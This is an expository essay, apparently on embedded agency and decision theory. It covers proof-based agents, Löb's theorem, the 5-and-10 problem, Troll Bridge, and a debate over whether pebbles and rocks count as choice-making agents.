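None of this is a reason to think that a machine stops being a CSA when its model includes physics. Salamon's definition doesn't require that the laws leave more than one future open, or that the machine be free in any deeper sense. Bob meets the definition even though L and S entail the bridge, because they do so through Bob's comparison of 66 and 52. Bob would stop being a CSA only if it dropped the comparison on learning the forecast, and its designer can prevent that.

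The physics does limit how a designer can define the would-values. For Bob's parcels, the choice of definition hardly matters. One definition supposes a miracle in one circuit just before the junction, and another supposes that some particles were in slightly different places last week. Neither change would affect the traffic or the ferry timetable, so the ferry is worth 52 either way. The definitions give different values when the payoff depends on the laws themselves or on fine details of the past, or when somebody has used those details to predict the agent.

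| How the agent supposes a different act | What it gives up | Suzie's bets | Bets on the laws | Bets on known initial conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT: as news | nothing, but the act needs some probability | Bet 2, wins $1 | for the laws | a, wins $10 |
| CDT with small miracles | the laws | Bet 1, loses $1 | against the laws | a, wins $10 |
| CDT with backtracking | the past | Bet 2, wins $1 | for the laws | b, wins $1 |
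| CDT with Gallow's models | closure | Bet 1, it seems, and loses $1 | for the laws | a, wins $10 |
| TDT: as a different output | what the laws and the past lead to | Bet 2, wins $1 | for the laws | a, wins $10 |

EDT and TDT take the winning side in every column, but these results depend on favorable assumptions. The EDT row assumes that the agent learns nothing else relevant from taking an option. EDT can go wrong when the agent does, as in the case of Bob's failing memory chip. The TDT row assumes that somebody has drawn a graph in which the initial conditions stay fixed while their consequences vary with the output. A person can easily draw one by hand for a bet with two options, but a machine would need a general method, which Soares and Fallenstein lacked.

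## Agents that can prove what they will do

A deterministic program that has a copy of its own source code is the purest case of the problem of impossible options, because no uncertainty in physics leaves its output open. If it returns 1 on a certain problem, its returning 2 is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 equaling 7337. In 2010 Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who posted on LessWrong as cousin_it, suggested that such a program could still give each option a would-value using only ordinary logic.

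### Would-values as theorems

Slepnev's post, *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, describes a world made of two programs. The program world() computes a payoff and calls agent() along the way. The program agent() returns a number that stands for an action, and it can read the source code of both. Here is Newcomb's problem, with 1 for taking the opaque box alone and 2 for taking both:

```
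def world():
    opaque = 1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0
    if agent() == 1:
        return opaque
    return opaque + 1000
```

The first call to agent() represents the predictor, who forecasts the choice by running the same program. Since world() takes no input, its output is a fixed number. *Controlling Constant Programs*, a sequel from the same year, therefore describes the agent as controlling a constant.

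The agent searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of sentences of the form

agent() = a → world() = u

When the search ends, the agent picks the sentence with the largest u and returns the a that goes with it, so it is a CSA that gets its would-values from theorems. Two such sentences are easy to prove without using the agent's own code, because replacing both calls with 1 makes the program return 1,000,000 and replacing both with 2 makes it return 1,000. The agent therefore returns 1 and gets the million.

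In logic, "P → Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. Since the agent returns 1, "agent() = 2 → world() = 1,000,000,000" is true. If the search found a proof of that statement, the agent would take both boxes in pursuit of a billion dollars.

Slepnev argues that this can't happen. A proof that taking both boxes yields a billion, combined with the easy proof that it yields 1,000, would prove that the agent doesn't take both boxes. But an agent that found the proof of the billion would take both boxes, so the logic would have proved a falsehood. A bogus proof of a low payoff for taking both boxes would also prove that the agent doesn't take them, and a proof of the billion would follow in a few more steps, with the same result. So if the logic proves only truths, and the length limit allows those extra steps, the only payoff the search finds for taking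 both boxes is 1,000.

The agent can't go through this argument itself and conclude that it won't return 2, which would undermine the result. The argument assumes that the agent's logic is consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent logic of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

### Five dollars or ten

A small change to the search makes the agent throw money away. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The universe is a program that pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent looks for a proof of any sentence of the form

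(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)

where A is its action, U is its payoff, and x and y are each 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. If it finds none in the time allowed, it takes the $10. One would expect it to find none. In fact, given enough time, it always finds one and takes the $5.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to standard logics such as Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, which can encode proofs as numbers and so express statements about what they can prove. The formula □P means "there is a proof of P". Löb's theorem is that if such a logic can prove □P → P, it can also prove P. So the logic can prove that a proof of P would be right only when it can prove P as well. This is surprising, because it seems the logic ought to be able to prove □P → P for every P.

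The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself and amounts to "if L is provable, then P".

1. Suppose L is provable. Then the logic can prove "if L is provable, then P", which is just L spelled out, and it can also prove that L is provable. Putting these together, it can prove P. So □L → □P.
2. We are assuming that the logic can prove □P → P. So □L → P.
3. But that is L itself, so the logic has now proved L.
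4. Since L is provable, step 2 gives P.

Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes 5 it gets 5, and if it takes 10 it gets 0". Suppose P is provable. Then the agent finds the proof and takes the $5, because 5 is more than 0. The first half of P is therefore true, and the second half is true because the agent does not take the $10. So if P is provable, P is true. This argument can be formalized in the logic using the code of the two programs, so □P → P is provable. By Löb's theorem, P is then provable too, so the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

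Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thinking won't correct the mistake, because acting on the proof makes its conclusion true. Slepnev's agent would have avoided this mistake. Even if it had found "A = 10 → U = 0", it would also have found "A = 10 → U = 10" and kept the larger figure, whereas this agent acts on the first proof that favours the $5.

Salamon asked what property a good chess player's would-values have that arbitrary ones lack. Accuracy alone is not enough, because both of this agent's would-values are true conditionals. A commenter on Slepnev's post gave an example that involves no proofs. The world pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. A malicious adviser is 99% confident that action 1 would pay 1 and that action 2 would pay 5. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both of the adviser's conditionals are then true, the first only because the agent did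 not take action 1, so checking the adviser's predictions against what happened would not expose it.

### The same theorem at work for good

Löb's theorem also lets programs cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) studies programs that read each other's source code before a one-shot game. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other to do so. Let P be "both FairBots cooperate". If P has a proof, each FairBot finds the proof it needs and cooperates, so □P → P is provable, and by Löb's theorem so is P. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, points out that FairBot is also safe from exploitation. As long as its logic proves only truths about the programs, it never cooperates with a defector.

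The result partly answers Soares and Fallenstein's question about how an agent could recognise its own algorithm written in a different programming language. FairBot doesn't need to recognise its own algorithm because it reasons about what the other program does, so two versions with completely different code can still cooperate. FairBot isn't a CSA, though, because it has no would-values. It looks for one proof, and its action depends on whether it finds it.

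A real program has to stop searching for proofs at some point, so the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. An earlier derivation assumed that checking a proof inside the logic takes a second proof whose length is at most proportional to the first. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) replaces that assumption with a weaker but proven bound, and shows that two copies of a bounded relative of FairBot cooperate once the limit is large enough. Levine lists how large the limit must be as an open problem, and suggests starting by tabulating the smallest limit at which two given programs cooperate. The same question applies to the 5-and-10 agent, which takes the $5 only if its search runs long enough.

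### Limiting or ordering the search

Searching short proofs first, and acting on the first one that settles which action to take, works with the two bills because the genuine proofs that taking $5 yields 5 and taking $10 yields 10 are very short. But *Embedded Agency* notes that spurious proofs can be short too, and that making the universe harder to predict barely lengthens them. If the universe is replaced by a complicated program that pays out the same amounts, the genuine proofs have to analyze the program, while the spurious one can avoid doing so.

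A commenter on a later post by Slepnev proposed discarding any conditional whose shortest proof works by disproving its premise. Slepnev replied that he could defeat this by adjusting the logic to make some proofs longer than others. A limit on proof length has a similar weakness, because it is an arbitrary number in the agent's code that the description of the world does not determine.

Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, order the search by payoff instead. Their agent starts with the best outcome and looks for a proof that each action in turn leads to it. It takes the first action for which it finds a proof, and moves on to the next-best outcome if it finds none. Against a copy in the prisoner's dilemma, it finds no proof that an action leads to a payoff of 3, since the copy will match it. It then proves that cooperating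 leads to 2, and cooperates.

Spurious proofs don't mislead this agent when it reasons about itself. If it could prove that it won't take some action, it could also prove that the action leads to the best possible outcome. It would then either take that action, contradicting the first proof, or take another action that provably leads to the best possible outcome.

The guarantee requires the agent to know whether a proof of any length exists, which no computer can determine in general. The agent also fails when outcomes depend on chance, or when other agents are searching for proofs about it and the logic is too weak to settle what they will find.

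The agent can even do worse because it predicts too well. Soares and Fallenstein describe Slepnev's game, in which a person and the agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both receive nothing. The person writes 9, reasoning that the agent is an excellent predictor, and the agent predicts this and writes 1.

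### Doing what one has proved one won't do

Slepnev's next model, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), builds on an idea he credits to himself and Vladimir Nesov. The agent begins by "playing chicken with the universe", which means that it immediately takes any action its logic proves it won't take. If there is no such action, it finds a provable payoff for each action and takes the action with the highest payoff.

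With the two bills, the agent can prove that taking the $10 pays 10 by reading the universe's code. Suppose it could also prove that taking the $10 pays 0. Together, the two results imply that the agent doesn't take the $10. The chicken rule would then make the agent take it, so its logic would have proved something false. If the logic is sound, then, each bill has exactly one provable payoff, and the agent takes the $10. The agent never has to act on the chicken rule. The rule only keeps its logic from proving what it will choose, so the agent can't derive anything from the fact that its choice is already determined.

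This seems to be the best of the repairs for simple problems because it clearly defines the right answer as the action the agent's logic proves to be best, if there is one. But it too needs an oracle that decides whether proofs exist. When some action has no provable payoff, the agent gives up, and Slepnev admitted that this often happens in games between players who are not alike. An agent with an unsound logic might also actually prove that it won't take the $5, and would then have to take it.

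### Probabilities and forced exploration

Outside toy problems, an agent can rarely prove the payoffs of its choices, so a practical agent would need probabilities for logical statements it has neither proved nor refuted. Levine describes one method, logical induction, which prices each statement like a share that pays out if the statement turns out to be true. The prices must be set so that no trader who computes reasonably fast and risks a limited sum can make unlimited profits. An agent could use these prices to estimate how likely an opponent is to cooperate before any proof is available.

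Uncertainty alone doesn't remove the difficulty. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the choice between the two bills can run into the spurious proof within that 95%. If the remaining doubt concerns its own hardware, it may value the untaken option the way Bob valued the ferry when Bob suspected a failing memory chip. *Embedded Agency* describes a similar agent, which keeps going left only because it expects that going right would mean a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits.

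The agent could instead occasionally try each action at random and learn from the results, which would give it real evidence about taking the $10 bill. It must not be able to predict when it will experiment, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about the rest.

But an act done rarely and unpredictably can have different results from the same act done habitually. Suppose the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. An occasional random theft might be profitable, since the interviewer can't foresee it and may not think a single lapse worth punishing. If the agent learned from such thefts that stealing is profitable and made it a policy, the interviewer would see that in the code and not hire it.

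### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019), which credits all of its results to Sam Eisenstat, sets a test that the chicken rule and random exploration both fail. An agent can cross a bridge or wade through a stream. Wading is worth 0 and crossing safely is worth 10. If the agent crosses for a "dumb reason", a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10. In the simplest version, the agent crosses for a dumb reason if it crosses when its logic is inconsistent.

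An agent that chooses the action with the highest payoff it can prove has the chicken rule built in, because a proof that it won't cross would let it prove any payoff for crossing. The agent can reason as follows within its logic.

1. Suppose I cross, although I can prove that crossing pays −10.
2. I cross only if I have proved that crossing pays at least 0.
3. So my logic has proved two different payoffs for something I actually do, and is inconsistent.
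4. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing really does pay −10.

So if the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove without this assumption that crossing yields −10, so it wades through the stream instead.

Staying off the bridge is defensible, since the agent can't prove its own consistency and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. But it is strange for the agent to be certain that the bridge would blow up, as if walking across could make arithmetic inconsistent. One commenter thought the reasoning was sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is safe, and therefore proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent logic can do. Demski agreed that this wasn't obviously wrong but compared it with chess, where you can't tell whether a move is mad until you have worked out where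 it leads. If you assume from the start that only a madman would play it, you may avoid a good move merely because you have never played it.

The version with probabilities is harder to defend. This agent crosses if it gives crossing a probability of zero, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected payoff. The troll blows up the bridge only when the zero-probability rule made the agent cross. If the agent gave the explosion a 1% chance, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9.8, and it should cross. But a similar proof makes it certain that crossing yields −10. The agent would give up the 10 even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a unit.

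Forced exploration doesn't help if the troll also counts a random experiment as a dumb reason to cross. A logical inductor that explores may cross safely many times, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and never crosses again. A simple learning program that does no logic will keep crossing if it starts out confident enough that crossing is a good idea.

The chicken rule is meant to stop spurious proofs, but in Troll Bridge it leads to another bad proof. Demski doesn't recommend dropping the rule, because the spurious proofs it blocks are much more common than trolls, and he accepts that Troll Bridge may be too hard for any agent that reasons logically. That seems a fair assessment of the problem's practical importance, but Troll Bridge still counts against defining "what would happen if I crossed" as whatever the agent can prove on the assumption that it crosses. Demski compares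 this approach with evidential decision theory, since in both cases the agent treats its own action as news.

### Changing the logic

If Löb's theorem causes the trouble, a designer might choose a logic in which it doesn't hold. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the theorem to self-referring sentences and three rules, all of which appeared in the proof above. The rules are that the agent can combine things it has proved, that if it has proved something, it can prove that it has, and that whatever follows from the logic alone is provable. The paper judges most formal models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy unsuitable for agents that reason about themselves, because the models rest on logics with these rules. But an agent that lacked one of the rules would have trouble either drawing conclusions or keeping track of what it knows.

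Another approach is to replace the arrow with a different kind of conditional. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory of counterpossibles, which are conditionals with impossible premises. A TDT agent needs these too, but they knew of no formal method for evaluating them that was suitable for making decisions. They thought some counterpossibles were intuitively clear. For example, we can explain how internet security would fail if P equaled NP, and the explanation would still make sense after someone proved that P ≠ NP.

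Logicians have since made progress on the general problem. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, start from two conditionals about Thomas Hobbes, who tried in vain to square the circle. It is true that if he had succeeded, we would have been surprised, but not that if he had succeeded, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured. Standard theories count both conditionals as true because squaring the circle is impossible.

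Huang and Wen add worlds where classical logic fails, and distinguish them from worlds that break only metaphysical laws, such as one where gold has a different atomic number. An impossible premise then no longer implies everything. Our agent therefore no longer has to accept "if I take the $10, I get 0", but this doesn't supply the right payoff. In the worlds where logic fails, any sentence can be true or false independently of the others, and whoever builds the model decides which of these worlds to use for a given premise.

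*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives a rule for evaluating actions that an agent is certain it won't take. When the agent considers such an action, it infers that it is in a different universe from the one it believed in, and it evaluates the action using its prior probabilities over the universes it considers possible. Under this rule, two agents who cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma can each be making a best response. The rule avoids the division by zero, but its answers depend on the prior. If a cosmic ray has hit the agent in most of the universes where it goes right, it will still expect disaster on the right.

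There is still no agreed account of what makes a would-value correct for an agent that fully understands itself. Salamon's definition doesn't settle this, so an agent that takes $5 because it assigns a would-value of $0 to taking the $10 is as much a CSA as one that takes the $10.

### Seeing the problem from outside

People have no trouble choosing the $10 bill over the $5 bill. If you ask someone who is about to take the $10 what would happen if they took the $5, they may say something absurd, such as that they would have to be blind. *Embedded Agency* observes that this does no harm, because they still rank the $5 lower. A formal agent, however, can hold an equally absurd belief about the $10 and take the $5 as a result.

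We can also see the right answer easily because we stand outside the problem. We describe the universe with a gap where the agent goes, try different agents in the gap, and compare what they earn. An agent inside the universe finds a world that already contains it, so it would have to work out for itself how to separate itself from the rest of that world. We made that separation for Bob when we drew up its table of routes.

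Soares and Fallenstein show how much depends on which part of the world we treat as the agent. Suppose their search advises a program that always returns "Low", instead of advising itself. The payoffs are 3 for "High", 2 for "Medium" and 1 for "Low". There is a short proof that the program never returns "Medium", so it is trivially provable that if it did, the payoff would be 3. If the search checks "Medium" before "High", it therefore recommends "Medium". We would recommend "High", but only because we imagine a different program in its place. This program has no list of options and no would-values, and nothing in it could take the advice. Soares and Fallenstein ask how complex a procedure must be before we call it an agent, and whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it would qualify.

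## The argument that even a pebble weighs alternatives

Readers of Salamon's posts were already arguing about rocks in 2009. Vladimir Nesov replied to her outline that he saw no salient distinction between CSAs and "jumbles of wires", because an agent is one kind of jumble. He described an agent as the equivalent of a highly compressed look-up table, and thought a good decision theory would be a general method for designing good jumbles.

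He is right that every CSA with a finite set of inputs has a matching table. Suppose Bob's traffic report gives the chance of arriving on time by each route as a whole percentage. A card covering every report would need 101 × 101 = 10,201 lines, while Bob needs only a search and the formula for a would-value. But compression doesn't make something a CSA. With Bob's prices, the card also shrinks to the rule "take the ferry if its chance is more than 37.5 points higher, and otherwise the bridge", and a machine that follows this rule stores no payoff for either route.

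Silas Barta went further than Nesov, writing that he could model any object as embodying "could" and "should" without making the model much more complicated. A planet "should" change its position and velocity according to the laws of motion and gravitation, and it "could" go elsewhere if other bodies had different positions and masses. Barta thought a planet was in the same situation as Yudkowsky's person on the cliff, since whatever it "wishes", it can only follow the path that physics allows. He suspected that Salamon was relying on a further requirement she hadn't stated.

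Her full definition did not satisfy him. He asked whether a system counts as a CSA only if somebody can physically extract the alternatives it is considering. If they must be able to do it now, people don't count, because nobody has the technology to do this to a person. If it need only be possible in principle, he thought a pebble would count too. His argument, with its unstated steps filled in, is this:

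1. A system is a CSA if somebody could in principle extract alternatives and payoffs from it.
2. Somebody who observes a pebble can learn the laws of physics from it.
3. Somebody who knows the laws can work out what would happen in any situation, including situations that never arise.
4. They can therefore list things the pebble "could" do, and assign zero utility to all of them except what the laws make it do.
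5. The pebble always does the thing on this list with the highest utility.
6. The same is true of every other object, so "there is no 'not-CSA' option".

The second premise comes from Yudkowsky, who, according to Barta, claims that one can find the laws of physics in a single pebble. This premise matters less than it seems to, because an observer who learned physics from a textbook could carry out the fourth step just as well.

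### A utility function for any behaviour

The fourth and fifth steps work for anything that happens. Let h* be the actual history of a system, and define

u(h) = 1 if h = h*, and 0 otherwise

No history scores higher than 1, so the system has done as well as it possibly could. A similar function works for a system that responds to inputs. If it answers each input x with the action π(x), define

u(x, a) = 1 if a = π(x), and 0 otherwise

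Following π then has an expected utility of 1, whatever the probabilities of the inputs. Any policy that differs from π on an input that might occur has a lower expected utility. Each of Bob's nine policies is best under its own utility function, including the policy of taking the bridge when the report is "jammed" and the ferry when it is "clear".

Saying that a system maximises *some* utility function therefore rules nothing out unless we restrict which functions are allowed. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes this point about Google Maps, which it describes as scoring several routes by distance and likely traffic, then displaying the best. According to the paper, one could fit a utility function to the program's actions, "as to any set of actions", but no single quantity to be maximised drives the program. We need this distinction between a fitted function and one that drives behaviour,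 although Salamon would draw the line elsewhere. The route scores do determine what appears on the screen, so the program is a CSA with respect to displaying routes, though not with respect to driving them.

Fitting a utility function to behaviour can still be useful. Economists infer people's preferences from their choices, though a LessWrong reader remarked in another discussion that doing so explains only the consistency of behaviour over time. If we watched Bob for a year and worked out how much it will pay for a better chance of arriving on time, we could use that consistency to predict what it would do when the ferry fare rose. We can't predict anything with the 1-and-0 function, because we have to know what Bob does before we can write the function down.

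The facts also don't determine the pebble's utilities. If it rolls left, utilities of 1 for left and 0 for right fit its behaviour, but so do 5 and −12. A function that gives everything the same value fits too, because then no action is better than the one it took. Bob's deliveries alone would also fit many sets of numbers, but his memory contains 66, 52 and 0, and somebody who read it as containing 5, −12 and 3 would be wrong.

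### Who makes the comparison

One reader answered the planet argument by defining an agent as an algorithm that, given an input, evaluates several possible outputs and picks the one that best satisfies its preferences. On this definition, we can tell whether something is an agent only by looking at its internal dynamics, and nothing inside a planet evaluates several choices.

Barta's example falls short of this definition. The planet "could" go elsewhere if other bodies were in different places, but that is a different *input*, and Bob's look-up card also gives different actions for different inputs. A CSA considers several outputs for the same input, whereas the laws, together with a planet's state and surroundings, yield only one path. We could add other paths by the method of McCarthy and Hayes, but then we would be supplying the alternatives ourselves.

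The third premise also gives Barta too much. Somebody in another discussion pointed out that physics plus the ability to consider counterfactuals leaves you with every possible history of the world. A decision procedure has to select a few of them to compare. Bob selects three himself, but an observer selects the pebble's, including rolling left and rolling right and leaving out turning into a whale.

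A second reader suggested that CSAs could be separated from other systems if their alternatives and utilities could in principle be physically extracted, even if we couldn't always tell which systems were CSAs. Barta disagreed, saying that anyone who knows the laws of nature can extract something functionally equivalent from any object. For example, we know from chemistry that a substance would fall to a lower energy state if it met the right catalyst. He thought this lower state was as much an "alternative" as anything on a CSA's list.

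The reader then replaced extraction with a stricter test: whether one could, in principle, observe physical representations of the alternatives and their utilities inside the system. If some process in the pebble represented the paths open to it and the utility of each, the pebble would arguably be a CSA. We have no evidence of such a process. The representations may exist in our minds when we model the pebble, but that doesn't put them in the pebble. We do have such evidence for chess computers, and the reader thought we were gathering it for the human brain, although people often overstate what brain scans have identified.

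This time Barta agreed, as long as somebody could specify which observations of a system count as evidence that it has considered several alternatives. He thought Salamon should be working on this, and that it would be messier than she supposed. He thus abandons the first premise and asks only for a criterion, which later writers have tried to supply with quantitative definitions of agency.

An ordinary physical system can represent something that doesn't happen. Another reader compared two database entries, one recording Obama as president and the other McCain. The entries have the same form, and only the outside world makes one true and the other false. Similarly, the 52 in Bob's memory is a pattern of electric charge whether or not Bob ever takes the ferry.

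Even without the stricter test, the pebble fails another part of Salamon's definition, which requires the search through the payoffs to trigger the action. Barta has to know which way the pebble rolls before he can give that direction a 1, so his utilities can't cause the roll. If he writes "left: 1, right: 0" in a notebook and then swaps the figures, the pebble still rolls left, whereas if we swap the 66 and the 52 in Bob's memory before the search, Bob drives to the ferry. This objection seems decisive against the argument as Barta stated it, because it applies however we interpret "extract".

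### Does a stone prefer the path of least action?

Barta had another way to place the utilities inside the pebble. He described the laws of physics as a network of counterfactuals that also contains "a species of preference (like energy minimization)". Those laws govern the pebble, so if they contain the preference, it isn't just part of the observer's description.

Some laws of physics do look like this. In mechanics, the action of a path is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, added up over the duration of the path:

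S = ∫ (kinetic energy − potential energy) dt

Throw a 1 kg stone straight up at 10 metres per second, and take gravity as 10 m/s². The stone rises 5 metres and returns to your hand after 2 seconds. Now compare this with other imaginable paths that start and end in your hand at the same times. If the height at time t is ct(2 − t), the path peaks at c metres, and its action is

S = (4/3)c² − (40/3)c

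| Path | Action (joule-seconds) | "Would-value" (action with the sign reversed) |
|---|---|---|
| stays at the height of your hand | 0 | 0 |
| rises 5 metres | −33.3 | 33.3 |
| rises 10 metres | 0 | 0 |

The stone takes the path with the highest number. The table looks very much like Bob's, and its numbers come from a law of physics rather than being chosen to fit the answer.

A reader objected that Barta was confusing a way of writing down the laws with the preference of an optimising system. The actual outcome can maximise many different functions under different constraints, and nothing singles out one of them as the system's preference. Newton's equations give the same path for the stone one moment at a time, from its starting position and speed, without mentioning any other path. The calculation with S also assumes that the stone will be back in your hand after 2 seconds. It compares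 ways of getting there, so it can't show that the stone chose that end.

The same reader observed that variational principles like this one also describe the behaviour of people and machines, and have nothing to do with what they prefer. If Bob misses a turning and falls off the bridge, its path obeys the principle just as much as the path of a successful delivery does. The principle therefore doesn't capture whatever is special about Bob's comparison of 66 with 52.

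Physical systems also don't always take the path of least action. The principle requires only that very small changes to the path leave the action unchanged to first order. A weight bouncing on a spring, followed for longer than half an oscillation, takes a path that meets this condition but doesn't have the least action. One reader thought this made such systems poor CSAs, since they show no preference between one local optimum and another. Someone replied that CSAs can't escape local optima either. A CSA can get stuck in one if its list leaves out the better options, but by definition it takes the best option on its list.

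The dispute also covered whether a planet might want something it isn't getting. Barta's opponent suggested that it might want to be a whale and be unable to become one. Barta answered that becoming a whale wouldn't minimise the planet's free energy, roughly the energy available to do work. He said that every system minimises its free energy within its own basin, as water runs downhill but doesn't jump out of a hollow to get lower still. He later granted that, if wanting the impossible counts, he had no evidence about the planet's wishes. He said he had offered free energy only as a quick check on such claims, and that the planet had at least not identified being a whale as a goal it was pursuing.

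As his opponent noticed, Barta's account leaves no room for error. If a planet should do whatever physics makes it do, it can never fail to do what it should. Bob, however, can earn less than the value it calculated. If it takes the bridge for an expected 66 and arrives late, it earns 20 − 10 = 10.

### Rocks as computers

Another reader argued that a rock processes information because it exchanges heat and electrons with its surroundings, and that this activity could almost certainly be decoded to fit any pattern. Barta disagreed, saying that reading an arbitrary computation into a random process requires an interpretation that keeps growing. A model that calls the rock a computer must therefore contain everything in the ordinary model of the rock plus a mass of random data. You also learn something new from a real computer, because it concentrates your probabilities on the right answer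 to a calculation.

He still held that rocks were agents under Salamon's definition, which he took to require only that we *could* understand a system's internal dynamics as a network of counterfactuals and preferences. The lengths of the two interpretations support him a little, since "Give a 1 to whatever the laws produce" adds one line to a model of the pebble, whereas decoding a chess program from its heat would add volumes. But that line fails his other test for a computer, because we learn nothing about the pebble from it that we hadn't already learned from the laws.

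The philosopher Hilary Putnam had defended the bolder claim about rocks in *Representation and Reality* (1988). A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. Putnam argued that every ordinary open system, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton that has no inputs or outputs. Suppose that an automaton runs through the states A, B, A, B. A rock never returns to exactly the same physical state, because light, heat and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it, so we can call its states at four successive moments r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. Now define

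A = r₁ or r₃

B = r₂ or r₄

Under this description, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, and the laws of physics take it from each state to the next.

This result alone might not worry Salamon, because rocks don't deliver parcels. But Putnam extended the argument to automata with inputs and outputs. He argued that a system implements every automaton with the same inputs and outputs, because we can define its internal states however we like. The machine that reads Bob's policy off a card makes the same deliveries as Bob, so it would also be running Bob's program, including the comparison of alternatives. That would be worse for Salamon than a pebble that counts as a CSA, because it would erase the difference between comparing alternatives and looking up the answer.

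David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that a system must have the right causal structure to implement an automaton. It must obey the automaton's rule in situations that don't occur as well as in the one that does. If the rule is that A leads to B, then any state of the system that counts as A must lead to one that counts as B, even if the system's surroundings had been slightly different. Putnam's rock doesn't meet this condition, because if a cloud had passed over at the second moment, the rock would have been in a state that the definitions of A and B don't include.

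Chalmers found that this requirement alone wasn't strong enough. A rock can meet it for any automaton without inputs if the rock contains a "clock", a part that reliably passes through a series of new states, and a "dial", a part that stays wherever it is set. We assign one dial position to each possible starting state of the automaton, then use Putnam's method to define the later states separately for each position. A similar trick works for automata with inputs if the rock has a part that records past inputs.

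He therefore added a requirement about parts. In most interesting computations, the overall state is a combination of many smaller states, like the contents of a computer's memory cells. Chalmers called such machines combinatorial-state automata (also abbreviated CSA, but unrelated to could/would/should agents). Each small state must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and the rule must hold for every combination of small states.

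This works well for Bob. Suppose it stores its three would-values in three memory cells, each holding a whole number from 0 to 99. There are 100³ = 1,000,000 combinations, and for each one Bob must take the route with the largest number (with some rule for ties). If the cells held 66, 70 and 0, for example, Bob would have to take the ferry. A rock is very unlikely to have three parts that can vary separately and jointly control its movements in this way. The machine with the card has no such parts, so it doesn't run Bob's program even though it makes the same deliveries.

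Suppose we record every voltage in Bob's circuits on a clear morning and build a device that forces identical circuits through the recorded voltages. Its three cells show 66, 52 and 0, and then it drives to the bridge, exactly as Bob did. If we change the 52 to a 70, it still drives to the bridge, because it is following the recording. In Bob the numbers produce the drive, while in the device the recording produces both the numbers and the drive. It may seem odd that what a machine is doing now should depend on what it would have done in other circumstances. In debates about consciousness, some people find it hard to believe that two systems could differ in experience because of connections that make no difference to anything at the time. The difficulty is smaller for CSAs because we are asking what produces the action, and Bob and the device differ in what actually produces it.

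### Trees, people and hunches

One participant in the planet thread distrusted any theory under which people could be interpreted as agents with preferences but a tree or a rock could not, "perhaps with ridiculous preference", since people are physical objects too. This reader imagined somebody who dies in 3000 BC, when no medicine could bring them back. The body affects the world no more than a tree does. We can imagine circumstances in which the dead person recovers and pursues their goals again, but we can also imagine some in which the tree turns into something that pursues goals. A theory that draws a line between them needs a rigorous account of where the line goes, not just an assumption that it falls around things like us.

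The reply was that the person's algorithm has stopped running, although one could in theory still retrieve it from the brain until the brain decays. For Salamon's purposes, that puts the dead person in the same class as a switched-off chess computer, which may contain the description of a comparison but isn't making one. The sceptic also offered a partial answer, suspecting that attempts to work out a rock's preferences could start in too many arbitrary places and wouldn't lead to the same result. For people, many different starting points might lead to nearly the same preferences. That would be a reason to treat people differently from rocks without relying on their resemblance to us, though this was only a guess.

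Barta also objects that people mostly act on heuristics. This seems to conflict with the pebble argument, since it removes most human behaviour from the class of CSAs, while the pebble argument makes everything a CSA. But the two objections form a better argument together than either does alone. People seldom qualify if a CSA must form and score several distinct alternatives before it acts. If acting on a hunch also counts as evaluating alternatives, Barta no longer sees what the definition excludes. Salamon wanted a definition that includes people and excludes rivers, and Barta doubted that there was one.

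Chalmers's requirement offers a position between the two readings, because it sets a definite standard and psychologists can find out when people meet it. Someone who spends a week deciding between three flats probably meets it, if a change in how they rated the second flat would have changed which one they rented, while someone who grabs a falling glass probably doesn't. Barta mentions laboratory experiments in which researchers could predict what a subject would do, and the subject then gave a plausible but invented reason for doing it. Predictability isn't evidence against comparison, since anyone who knows Bob's figures can predict what he will do. The invented reasons are better evidence, because a person who picks a flat on a hunch and rates all three afterwards has would-values that come from the choice, just as Barta's utilities for the pebble come from the way it rolls.

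He also suggested that a heuristic contains the compressed results of evaluations that evolution made long ago, and asked whether a chess program built that way would count as a non-CSA. By Salamon's definition, it would if it compared no alternatives when it moved, no matter how many comparisons went into building it.

### Scales and slopes

The strongest version of the pebble argument I can construct for Barta uses real physical pulls instead of invented utilities. The slope determines how strongly a pebble on a hillside is pulled in each direction, and the pebble rolls in the direction of the strongest pull. If we tilt the ground the other way, it rolls the other way. The pebble seems to pass the test that Bob passed when we swapped the numbers in its memory.

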